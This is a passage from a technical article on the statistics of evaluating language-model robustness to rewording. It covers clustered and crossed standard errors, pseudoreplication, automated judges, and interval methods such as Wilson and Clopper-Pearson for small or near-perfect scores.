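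Resampling only the responses, with the statements held fixed, answers the narrower question about the tested statements. The blogger cstorm125 (2026) shows in *Benchmaxxing Series* how easily the two questions get confused. In a simulated test of 4,000 questions with eight runs each, resampling questions gave about ±1.6 percentage points and resampling runs about ±0.8. Even ±0.8 is too wide for the fixed questions, because each resample kept one run per question while the score could have used all eight. cstorm125 also demonstrates an error he or she attributes to existing papers, which is to divide the result by the square root of the number of resamples, here 30. This shrinks the interval to ±0.12, and two identical models then come out "significantly" different about 40% of the time. The division is wrong because running more resamples adds no information about the model.

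### What more responses can buy

Collecting more responses per statement reduces only the response noise. In the next table, the number of statements stays at 40, as in the running example, while the number of responses per statement varies.

| Responses per statement | Total responses | Effective sample size | Naive standard error | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0.0632 | 0.0632 |
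| 5 | 200 | 91 | 0.0283 | 0.0420 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 122 | 0.0126 | 0.0362 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 130 | 0.0063 | 0.0350 |
| unlimited | | 133 | 0 | 0.0346 |

Increasing the number of responses per statement from one to five reduces the standard error considerably, but increasing it from 25 to 100 reduces it by only about 3%. However many responses are collected per statement, the effective sample size cannot exceed *n*/ρ, which is 133 here. Using the same 1,000 responses to cover 200 statements, with one response to each of five wordings, would give a standard error of 0.0188, about half the present figure.

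Under Miller's stopping rule, further responses per question have little effect once the variance from response noise, divided by the number of responses, is much smaller than the variance between questions. In Miller's true/false example, response noise makes up two thirds of the variance with one response per question. Two responses therefore cut the variance of the score by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

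Measurements on real models show the same limit. Zhang and colleagues ran four open models on four benchmarks, once with the randomness switched off and once with 50 random responses to each prompt. If responses were independent, 50 of them would shrink the standard error about sevenfold. The largest reduction was twofold, from 1.82 to 0.91 percentage points for Ministral 8B on the reasoning test MuSR. For Llama 3.1 70B on the much larger MMLU-Pro, the standard error fell only from 0.44 to 0.40. The comparison is imperfect because switching off the randomness can change the score as well as its error. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% on MuSR without randomness and 29.0% with it.

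The right number of responses therefore depends on ρ, which can differ greatly between uses of the same questions. In one experiment, Indeed gave small open models maths questions from MMLU-Pro five times, with and without an instruction to think step by step, and measured the difference in correctness. For Gemma 3 12B, the ρ of that difference was 0.89, and five runs left the interval at 97% of its single-run width. For Qwen 3 8B, ρ was 0.02, and five runs cut the width to 46%. The formula √([1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / *m*), which follows from the design effect, predicted both results closely.

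A small pilot with a few responses per statement is enough for a first estimate of ρ. The usual method compares two mean squares from an analysis of variance. One is *m* times the variance of the statement averages, 25 × 0.0525 = 1.312 in the running example. The other is the average variance within statements, 0.112. Then

ρ = (1.312 − 0.112) / (1.312 + 24 × 0.112) = 0.30.

The estimate can come out slightly negative when the true value is near zero, as it did for Qwen 3 8B on biology questions. Analysts then set it to zero.

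The best number of responses per statement also depends on cost. If writing and checking a new statement and its wordings costs as much as *c* responses, the standard error for a fixed budget is smallest with about √(*c*(1 − ρ)/ρ) responses per statement, a standard result from survey sampling. With ρ = 0.3, that means 5 responses when *c* is 10 and 15 when *c* is 100. The 25 in the running example would be the best choice only if a statement cost as much as roughly 270 responses, which is conceivable for scenarios that experts write by hand but hard to believe for statements that another model paraphrases. Indeed's suggestion to start with three or five runs per input fits the cheaper end of this range.

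There are still good reasons to collect more responses. The standard error for only the tested statements keeps falling toward zero, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses. Testers also need repeated responses to the same wording to separate wording effects from response noise, whether or not those responses make the mean more precise. Sometimes testers can get the effect of unlimited responses without collecting them. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and no prior reasoning, and the software provides the probability of each letter, Miller recommends using the probability of the scored letter in place of sampled answers. This removes the response noise and gives the bottom row of the table.

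### Pseudoreplication and the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Ecologists have made the same mistake. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, named it pseudoreplication and defined it as testing for an effect with an error term that does not fit the hypothesis. In one example, a researcher compares how fast maple leaves decay on a lake bottom at depths of 1 and 10 metres. Sinking eight bags of leaves at one spot at each depth can show that the two spots differ, but not that the depths differ, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. To test the effect of depth, the researcher would have to spread the bags out at each depth.

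Hurlbert examined 176 field experiments and found the error in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. More data makes the error worse. Suppose a field has 52 beetles per square metre in one half and 50 in the other, and a researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. A standard test finds a false effect 6% of the time with three samples from each half, 16% with 30, and 88% with 300. If the researcher instead assigns many small plots at random to be sprayed or not, the rate stays at 5% for any number of plots. Two random sets of 20 statements would behave like the two halves of the field. Their true means differ a little by chance, and enough responses to each will make that chance difference statistically significant.

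The kind of pseudoreplication that applies to a robustness test is the one Hurlbert calls sacrificial. The experiment has genuine replicates, such as 40 statements, but the analyst pools the measurements and discards the information on how the replicates differ. Hurlbert recommends reducing each experimental unit to a single mean and leaving the individual samples out of the formal analysis. In Hurlbert's view, more elaborate methods detect no more and offer more chances to go wrong. Taking several samples per unit is still worthwhile because it makes each unit's mean more precise, but it adds no degrees of freedom to the test.

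In psychology, Herbert Clark made the corresponding argument about words in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Experimenters would show a list of words to a group of people, average over the words for each person, and test whether an effect held across people. This treated the people as a sample but not the words, so the result extended to other people but only to the same words. Yet the experimenters drew conclusions about language in general. In a simulation by Forster and Dickinson, reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a test that allowed for variation among people only, or among words only, gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases.

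A robustness test of one model is an extreme form of Clark's case. The model is the only subject, so the tester can generalize only to other language items. Averaging the responses to each statement and then comparing those averages corresponds to what psychologists call a by-items analysis.

Clark's critique strongly influenced how psychologists analyse such data, but Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, objected to how researchers applied it. According to lecture slides by Schuurman (2011), they argued that experimenters seldom choose words at random. Experimenters match words across conditions on properties such as length, or rotate the same words through all conditions, and either practice removes much of the variation that worried Clark. With careful matching, the ordinary test across people suffices.

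The objection holds for comparisons between conditions. A robustness test matches each statement's original wording with its rewordings, so much of the difference between statements cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. But the mean score of 0.80 is not a difference between conditions, so its standard error includes the full variation between the 40 statements.

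## What changes when the same wordings are applied to every statement?

In the running example, each of the 200 wordings belongs to a single statement. Many testers instead write a few templates and put every statement into each of them. If one template makes the model waver more often, it affects all 40 statements, and a standard error clustered by statement misses that effect.

### Nested and crossed wordings

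In statistical terms, paraphrases are nested in statements, because each belongs to only one, and shared templates are crossed with statements.

A spreadsheet can hide whether statements share the same wordings or each have their own paraphrases, because the wording column may run from 1 to 5 in both cases. With paraphrases, the analyst should give every wording its own label, so that software does not treat the third paraphrases of two statements as the same wording. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of how automated judges react to rewording, made a similar mistake. It inferred the grouping of its items from their names and so missed, on two of its four tasks, that some items came from the same source record. Correcting this did not change any conclusions there.

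With shared templates, each statement's average is the sum of the overall mean, the statement's own departure from it, the average effect of the five templates, and noise. The average template effect is the same for all 40 statements, so it shifts the test's mean but not the differences between statement averages. The clustered standard error depends only on those differences, so it doesn't reflect the average template effect. With paraphrases, wording effects vary from statement to statement, so they do contribute to the standard error.

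### The variance of the mean

For *N* statements, *W* shared wordings and *R* responses to each combination,

variance of the mean = σ²ₛ/*N* + σ²w/*W* + σ²ₛw/(*NW*) + σ²ᵣ/(*NWR*).

Suppose the five wordings in the running example are now templates whose effects have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so σ²w = 0.03² = 0.0009. The other figures are unchanged.

| Term | Source of the variation | In the example |
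|---|---|---|
| σ²ₛ/*N* | the model does better on some statements than on others | 0.048/40 = 0.001200 |
| σ²w/*W* | a template raises or lowers scores on all statements | 0.0009/5 = 0.000180 |
| σ²ₛw/(*NW*) | a template helps on some statements and hurts on others (the interaction) | 0 |
| σ²ᵣ/(*NWR*) | the model responds differently to an identical prompt | 0.112/1000 = 0.000112 |

The terms add up to 0.001492, and the square root is 0.0386. The clustered standard error is still 0.0362, only slightly too small. The gap widens as the test grows, because the template term does not depend on *N*.

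| Statements | Clustered by statement | Correct standard error | Coverage of the clustered "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.0362 | 0.0386 | 93% |
| 400 | 0.0115 | 0.0176 | 80% |
| 4,000 | 0.0036 | 0.0139 | 39% |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.0134 | 0% |

More statements cannot bring the standard error below 0.0134, which is 3 points divided by √5. Only more templates can.

A small wording effect shared by all statements can add more to the standard error than a large one that differs between statements. In the earlier version with paraphrases, wording effects with a standard deviation of 14 points raised the standard error only to 0.0373 because they averaged out over 200 separate wordings, whereas the 3-point template effects average out over only five wordings.

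For a claim about only these five templates, the template term drops out and the clustered figure is correct.

### Messing's measurements

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the same reasoning to whole evaluation pipelines, including the model that does the scoring. The paper fits a mixed model of the form

score = overall mean + item + prompt wording + temperature + model + two-way interactions + remaining error + response noise,

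where temperature is the setting that controls randomness and "model" can mean either the tested model or the judge. Items and wordings are random factors, while temperature and model are fixed. The fitted variances then go into a longer version of the formula above.

One demonstration uses Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. Three judge models scored 4,676 of these matches under five wordings of their instructions. Messing took the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording as the true value, then built ordinary confidence intervals from one judge with one wording. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches, but with 2,000 the intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they narrowed around the result for that one combination, which differed from the average.

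Messing's own intervals kept their coverage at 95% or more. They are too wide if the claim concerns only the judges and wordings in the panel, since they also allow for new ones. In simulations with a fixed panel as the target, they covered the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

Two other demonstrations show where the uncertainty came from. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, three judges decided whether 141 responses were safe. Differences in their strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the mean, and their disagreements about particular items made up another 16.7%. The main effect of prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions that needs no judge, all the terms involving prompt wording together made up 2.7% of the variance. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

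### Why wording matters little in some tests

The safety figure is weak evidence about the tested models' robustness, because Messing reworded the instructions to the judge and kept the models' existing responses unchanged. Even so, another 12.4% of the variance came from wordings that made particular judges stricter or more lenient.

The MMLU figure does concern the tested models, but it seems to conflict with the results of Romanou and colleagues, who attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to changes in the prompt. For individual models across all their question sets, the share was roughly half for most of the freely downloadable models and over 25% for the commercial ones. The results differ partly because Messing gives shares of the variance of the mean, after dividing each component by the number of items, wordings or responses, while Romanou and colleagues give shares of the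 variance of single answers.

In the running example, the same 3-point template effect accounts for 0.6% of the variance of a single response, 12% of the variance of the mean with 40 statements, and 58% with 400. Romanou and colleagues' method would give a much higher figure than 0.6%. They treat changes such as added typos as nested within questions and ran each prompt once, so their wording component includes everything that varies within a question. In the original running example, where wordings had no effect, that component would be about 70% of the variance, all of it response noise. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 with the randomness set to zero, so noise probably inflates their figures much less.

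The choice of wordings also matters. Romanou and colleagues found paraphrases mostly harmless. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average drop was 0.38 percentage points under the most damaging paraphrase, against 6.49 under the most damaging word-level change, such as typos or extra spaces. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 responses to each. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in the ideas' originality, but only 4% of the variance in their number. Some prompts told the model to adopt a creative persona or avoid generic ideas, so the 36% includes the effects of changes to the task itself.

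Scoring can create wording effects that have little to do with the model's knowledge. Messing left out a fifth MMLU wording, which did not ask for a letter, because many responses to it were cut off before reaching an answer. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the wording share from 2.7% to 70%. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect across 12 templates. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the small model Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 28 points under the usual automatic scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answer options, but only 0.5 points when a second model judged the written answers. A tester who finds a large template effect should therefore read some of the failed responses before attributing it to the model.

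Prompt sensitivity also depends on the model and the prompt format. On MMLU, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models in a series and models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive. Adding one worked example to the prompt also reduced sensitivity substantially.

Finally, template effects can cancel in the average over a whole test. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) reports results for 15 open models on MMLU under 100 templates. The score gap between the best and worst templates was relatively small across all 57 subjects combined, but for most models it averaged around 10 points within single subjects. A template that raised scores in one subject often lowered them in another. In the formula, this variation is mostly interaction, which does shrink as the test covers more subjects.

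### Automated judges

An automated judge has the same statistical effect as a shared template. If one judge scores all 1,000 responses in the running example and is 3 points too lenient, the mean is 3 points too high no matter how many statements the test has. To account for this, the formula needs another term, the variance between judges divided by the number of judges.

Judges can differ widely in their scores. When *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had several models score the same texts, differences between the texts explained only 34.4% of the variation in scores on average, and 13% for scores of the texts' "integrity".

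Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied this effect in benchmarks that compare AI systems, using 350,000 judgments. Some judges favor particular systems, and testing more items with the same judge does not reduce that error. Anand measures reliability as the share of variance in average scores that reflects lasting differences between systems. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, two judges reached a reliability of 0.75 with 30 items, while a single judge needed 77. A single judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of items.

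That ceiling depends on the panel and the scoring method. On MT-Bench, with a generic scale from 0 to 5, it was 0.60 with nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, and 0.80 with the six current judges. When judges chose the better of two responses, the ceiling rose to 0.99, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.

Repeating a rating with the same model and instructions hardly improves reliability. In Kishore's simulated ratings, each combination of model and instructions gave consistent results over five runs, with a coefficient of about 0.93. But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when other models and wordings were treated as equally acceptable. Five runs of one combination raised it to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two wordings each raised it to 0.88.

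Averaging over judges does not remove a bias they share. Kishore built a preference for long responses into all the simulated judges, and none of the usual agreement measures revealed it. It appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between judge and human scores with response length. This kind of bias can affect a robustness test if some wordings draw longer responses than others.

Anand also found that the service passing requests to the models was storing their responses and reusing them. As a result, 99.8% of the repeats initially came back as exact copies, and response noise appeared to be zero. This fault can affect any test with repeated runs, so a tester who sees identical repeats should rule it out before concluding that a model is perfectly consistent.

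### Estimating the standard error from crossed data

Two-way clustering extends the clustered standard error to data grouped in two ways. The analyst adds the variance clustered by statement to the variance clustered by wording, then subtracts the variance clustered by statement–wording pair, because the first two calculations both count responses that share a statement and a wording.

The method needs many groups in both directions, and five templates are too few. In the running example with templates, the plain formula gives about 0.034 on average, below both the one-way figure of 0.036 and the correct 0.0386. The wording averages all cover the same 40 statements, so variation between statements cancels out of the part the formula adds for wordings but not out of the part it subtracts. With 50 templates, this downward bias would be a tenth as large.

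If every combination has the same number of responses, a simple calculation avoids the bias:

SE² = (variance of statement averages)/*N* + (variance of wording averages)/*W* − (variance of leftovers)/(*NW*).

The leftover for a statement–wording pair is its average, minus the statement average, minus the wording average, plus the overall mean. To get the variance of the leftovers, the analyst divides their sum of squares by (*N* − 1)(*W* − 1). With the values to expect in the running example,

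0.0525/40 + 0.00146/5 − 0.0224/200 = 0.00149,

and the square root is again 0.0386.

A crossed mixed model does the same job and also works when some responses are missing. It gives each statement, each wording and each statement–wording pair its own random offset. In the R package lme4, which Kishore and Messing both use, the model is `score ~ 1 + (1|statement) + (1|wording) + (1|statement:wording)`, and the tester needs the standard error of the intercept. According to *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual models, such crossed models are standard in psycholinguistics.

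With one response per pair, neither method can separate the interaction from response noise. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, combines the two into a single remainder, as is usual. This doesn't affect the standard error of the mean, because both terms are then divided by *NW*.

Neither method can make up for having few templates. If five templates give an estimated standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 1.8 to 8.6 points, even if the five template averages contain no noise. With 400 statements, the standard error of the mean could then be anywhere from 0.014 to 0.040. With ten templates, the interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.1 to 5.5 points, and with 30 it runs from 2.4 to 4.0. A tester who wants to make a general claim from five templates can use a variance estimate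 from a larger test of similar models and templates.

### How many wordings to run

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, splits this decision into two steps. A pilot, called a G-study, estimates the variance components. A D-study then uses them in the variance formula to compare possible designs.

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for choosing only the number of wordings. The tester chooses a margin of error (the paper suggests one percentage point), runs an inexpensive reference model on about 100 wordings of the prompt, and draws many subsets of each size from the results. The recommended number of wordings is the smallest subset size at which 95% of the subset averages fall within the chosen margin of the overall average.

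For a large pool of templates, this amounts to

*W* = (1.96 × σw / margin)².

Template effects of 3 points require 35 templates. The four MMLU wordings that Messing kept, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points, would require about three. The 28 points that Hua and colleagues found under automatic scoring would require about 3,000, so it makes sense to fix the scoring first. Lior and colleagues also found that the number of templates needed varied between models and datasets, although the number for the small Llama 3.1 8B was a safe upper limit for the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

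The recipe keeps the questions fixed, so its margin leaves out the variation between statements. With only 40 statements, using 35 templates instead of five would reduce the standard error for the general claim slightly, from 0.0386 to about 0.036.

PromptEval, from Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, makes large numbers of templates affordable by running each one on only a few questions. The computer repeatedly picks a template with the fewest runs so far and pairs it with one of the least-used questions. A statistical model then fills in the missing combinations. In its simplest form,

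log-odds of a correct response = easiness of the template − difficulty of the question.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on one question and 50% on another under an average template. A template that is 0.2 harder in log-odds would lower those rates to about 77% and 45%. On MMLU, the method estimated how accuracy was distributed across 100 templates with the same number of evaluations as running two templates in full.

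The result is more informative than a mean. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the median for typical performance and the 5% quantile for users who know little about writing prompts. According to *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, 200 runs were usually enough to estimate the median accurately, but the extremes needed more. The simple model assumes that a template is equally easy or hard for every question, but the subject-level results on MMLU contradict this. Maia Polo and colleagues reduced this problem in their tests by fitting each subject separately.

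The same idea helps when the only goal is a precise mean. The next table shows different ways to divide the running example's 1,000 responses, assuming template effects of 3 points and no interaction.

| Statements | Templates | Responses per statement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 25 (five per template) | 0.0386 |
| 40 | 25 | 25 (one per template) | 0.0367 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0326 |
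| 200 | 5 | 5 (one per template) | 0.0231 |
| 200 | 100 | 5 (each under a different template) | 0.0190 |

The design in the last row, which uses each template ten times, gives the smallest standard error because no single template has much influence on the mean. It still tests each statement in five wordings, so the tester can see where answers change. But two statements may differ in strict consistency only because one was assigned harder templates.

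Messing's experiments on real data show the same pattern. On the safety benchmark, using three judges with three wordings each cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, but took nine times as many judge calls. Running all five wordings eight times with each of the three judges took 120 times as many calls as one judge and one wording, and reduced the standard error by only a further 5%.

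Using a pool of 200 MMLU questions, Messing compared ways of allocating the same number of runs. Asking each question three times under one wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as adding questions first and then wordings. Running each question once under one wording worked well until the questions ran out, after which its error stopped falling. The plan that went on to add wordings ended with about half that error. Wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the original analysis, but once every question was in use, the choice of questions no longer added any error and wording was one of the few sources left to reduce.

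## Which confidence interval suits few statements or scores near 0% and 100%?

Suppose a model keeps its position on all 20 statements of a small test, with one response to each. Its score is 100%, and the normal formula used so far gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0. The 95% interval therefore runs from 100% to 100%, which excludes any lower true rate. But a model with a true rate of 90% would get a perfect score in 12% of such tests.

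The formula fails because it estimates the noise from the observed score, and a perfect score includes no failures to estimate it from. Three other methods avoid this problem.

| Score | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 83% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 75% to 99.9% | 76% to 99% |
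| 16 of 20 | 62% to 98% | 58% to 92% | 56% to 94% | 58% to 92% |

### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval contains every true rate that is compatible with the score. For each candidate rate θ, the standard error comes from θ itself, √(θ(1 − θ)/*n*), instead of from the score. The candidate stays in the interval if the score lies within 1.96 of these standard errors. A true rate of 90% implies a standard error of 6.7 points, which puts a perfect score 1.5 standard errors away, so 90% stays in. A true rate of 80% implies 8.9 points, which puts a perfect score 2.2 standard errors away, so 80% drops out. Solving for the two limits gives, with *z* = 1.96 and score *p*,

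[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For a perfect score, the lower limit of the Wilson interval simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *z*²). With *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96, this is 20/23.84, or 83.9%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes the centre of the interval as a weighted average of the score and one half. The effect is similar to adding about two successes and two failures to the data.

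The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a score at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% probability. For 20 out of 20, solving θ²⁰ = 0.025 gives a lower limit of 83.2%. The upper limit works the same way for scores at least as low as the observed one. For *s* successes out of *n*, the limits are the 2.5% point of a Beta(*s*, *n* − *s* + 1) distribution and the 97.5% point of a Beta(*s* + 1, *n* − *s*) distribution. This method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true rate and sample size, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

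A Bayesian interval starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst assumes about the true rate before seeing data. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. With this prior, the updated distribution after *s* successes in *n* responses is Beta(*s* + 1, *n* − *s* + 1), and the interval is usually its middle 95%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this interval, an interpretation that is not valid for an ordinary confidence interval.

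When a model scores 20 out of 20, the interval covering the middle 95% of the distribution stops at 99.9% because it leaves out the top 2.5%. This excludes the possibility that the model never fails. For a perfect score, the shortest range that contains 95% of the distribution is the better choice because it includes 100%, running from 86.7% to 100% in this example.

The Wilson interval is a good default for binary scores with one score per statement, such as strict consistency. For the results of Alali and colleagues, the Wilson intervals run from 80% to 99% for GPT-5 (23 of 24 issues) and from 35% to 72% for Mistral-7B (13 of 24), treating the issues as a sample of similar issues. The Clopper-Pearson interval is preferable when guaranteed coverage matters more than a narrow interval, for example when a score must meet a safety threshold.

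The Wilson interval also works for repeated responses to a single prompt, because these are independent draws at one fixed rate. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for this purpose and reports coverage close to 95% with as few as three runs. If a model keeps its position in five out of five responses to one wording, the interval runs from 57% to 100%, so five such responses are weak evidence that the wording is safe.

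### How badly the normal formula does

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often the intervals from these methods contain the true accuracy. The CLT is the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent values follow a roughly normal distribution. The researchers drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They applied every method to each test and repeated this 80,000-test experiment five times.

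With 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at all four sample sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all true accuracies, so it can be larger at a particular accuracy. For 100 questions, a direct calculation gives a coverage of 94% if the true accuracy is 50%, but 88% if it is 95%. At 95% accuracy, only about five of the 100 answers are failures, and the estimate of the noise depends on those few. The number of failures (or of successes, if those are rarer) is therefore a better guide to whether the normal formula is safe than the number of statements. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no fixed sample size above which the normal formula becomes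 safe.

In Anglin's simulations with a true rate of 95%, the normal interval contained the true rate in 66% of samples of 20 responses and 40% of samples of 10. Most of the misses came from perfect scores, which have a probability of 36% with 20 responses and 60% with 10. A perfect score produces a zero-width interval at 100%, which excludes the true rate. The Wilson interval's coverage never fell below 89% in the same simulations.

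The ordinary bootstrap fails for the same reason. If all 20 statements pass, every resample consists of 20 passes, and the interval again has no width. Its coverage in Anglin's samples of 20 was also 66%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared many interval methods on 15 to 100 items, using artificial data and subsets of real benchmark results. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost all cases, and Arawjo advises against them for fewer than 100 items. Indeed's bootstrap did well in the simulation described earlier, but that simulation had 200 inputs and a true accuracy of 70%, far from 0% or 100%.

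### Did the simulation favour the Bayesian method?

Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies in their main experiment from a uniform distribution, which is also the prior their Bayesian method assumes. By definition, a 95% Bayesian interval has exactly 95% coverage on average when the true values come from its prior, so the method's near-perfect result was guaranteed. The result for the Wilson interval is more informative because that interval uses no prior.

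Bowyer and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which the analysis used a uniform prior but the true accuracies did not come from it. They drew the accuracies from narrower distributions centred on 50%, about 83% and about 17%, and in other runs fixed the accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95%. With few questions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide under the narrower distributions, but this problem faded quickly as the number of questions grew. Their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal formula. A uniform prior is therefore reasonably safe for a single accuracy. Grouped data need a second prior, on how much the groups differ, and the checks for grouped data are less complete.

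### Why pooled responses don't belong in these formulas

The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson methods correct the shape of the interval, but both assume that all *n* scores are independent. In the running example, the Wilson interval for 800 successes in 1,000 pooled responses runs from 0.774 to 0.824, almost the same as the naive normal interval. Both intervals are therefore too narrow for a claim about statements in general.

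Pooling repeated responses causes the largest error when scores are near 0% or 100%, where methods such as the Wilson interval look most attractive. Suppose the model keeps its position in all 25 responses to each of the 40 statements. The Wilson lower limit is 99.6% if all 1,000 responses are pooled, but 91% if each statement counts once, for a sample of 40.

Measured differences can be even larger than in the running example. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) has models play games, with repeated trials sharing the same game and prompt. It compares Wilson intervals on the pooled trials with a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole conditions. The bootstrap intervals were 4.1 times as wide for the median model and 7.6 times as wide for all models combined. In Anglin's simulations, between 5 and 50 people each wrote about 30 texts, with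 a ρ of about 0.11. An unadjusted Agresti-Coull interval, which is a Wilson-type interval, covered the true rate of 90% only about 65% of the time.

### Intervals for statement averages

Averaging within statements solves the problem of dependence but leaves fractional values such as 0.84, for which Wilson has no direct formula. The usual choice is a *t* interval,

mean ± *t* × (standard deviation of the statement averages / √*n*),

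where *t* replaces 1.96 and depends on the number of statements. It is larger than 1.96 because the standard deviation is itself an estimate, and a poor one when there are few statements. The multiplier is 2.02 for 40 statements, 2.26 for 10 and 2.78 for five.

The interval built from the clustered standard error and the normal multiplier lacks this correction, and the standard error itself is slightly too small with few statements. Even if the statement averages follow a normal distribution, this "95%" interval covers the true value about 94% of the time with 40 statements, 90% with 10 and 85% with five. Bowyer and colleagues also found that it fell short of its stated coverage in small tests with simulated grouped data.

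Statement averages are rarely normally distributed. When a model does well, most averages lie near 100% and a few lie far below. A small sample can easily miss the low ones, which makes the mean too high and the standard deviation too small. The interval should therefore extend further below the mean than above it, but a *t* interval is symmetric and can even extend past 100%.

For fractional scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo's simulations favour a *t* interval on the log-odds scale. A standard method is to convert the mean, *p*, to log-odds, divide its standard error by *p*(1 − *p*), apply the *t* multiplier and convert the limits back. In the running example, the log-odds of 0.80 are 1.386 and the standard error becomes 0.0362/0.16 = 0.226. The limits are 0.928 and 1.844, which convert back to 0.717 and 0.863. Arawjo tested one score per item and left validation for repeated runs to future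 work, so the evidence for averages of repeated responses is indirect.

Anglin adapts the Wilson interval to grouped data, following earlier work on clustered surveys. The adaptation replaces *n* in the Wilson formula with

*n** = (number of responses / design effect) × (1.96 / *t*)².

The first factor is the effective sample size from the earlier section, and the second adjusts for the small number of statements. In the running example, *n** is 122 × (1.96/2.02)² ≈ 115. Bowyer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for grouped data of this kind. In Anglin's simulations, the method using *n** had coverage close to 95% with both 3 and 30 texts per person.

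The next table applies the methods to the running example and to a smaller version with 10 statements, assuming the same mean, the same ρ and 25 responses per statement.

| Method | 40 statements | 10 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson on pooled responses (wrong) | 0.774 to 0.824 | 0.746 to 0.845 |
| Normal, on statement averages | 0.729 to 0.871 | 0.658 to 0.942 |
| *t*, on statement averages | 0.727 to 0.873 | 0.636 to 0.964 |
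| *t* on the log-odds scale | 0.717 to 0.863 | 0.590 to 0.918 |
| Wilson with *n** | 0.718 to 0.863 | 0.599 to 0.915 |

With 40 statements and a score of 0.80, the choice among the last four methods makes little difference. With 10 statements, the lower limit in the last row is about six points below that of the normal interval. The two asymmetric methods give nearly the same results, although they work differently.

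If every response succeeds, the statement averages don't vary, so neither *t* interval works and ρ can't be estimated from the data. The cautious solution is to count each statement once, which amounts to assuming ρ = 1 and gives the lower limit of 91% for 40 statements. A tester who can justify a ρ of 0.3 from a similar test could use *n** = 115 and report a lower limit of 97%.

In Anglin's bootstrap results, with 20 people and about 30 texts per person, resampling only people had a coverage of 91.7%, while also resampling their texts had 94.7%. (Both versions included an artificial extra person with one success and one failure, to prevent zero-width intervals.) The earlier advice against resampling responses within each resampled statement still holds, because the higher coverage comes from two errors that roughly cancel. With 20 groups, an interval without the small-sample correction is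 about 10% too narrow, and at a ρ of 0.11, double counting the response noise makes it about 10% wider. With many statements, the interval is no longer too narrow without the correction, so double counting makes it too wide. The adapted Wilson interval corrects for the number of groups directly, so it is the safer choice for a mean score.

### The beta-binomial model

Another approach is to model how the statements differ. Bowyer and colleagues assume that each statement *t* has its own success rate θₜ, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ:

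θₜ ~ Beta(*d*θ, *d*(1 − θ)),

number of successes on statement *t* ~ Binomial(*m*ₜ, θₜ).

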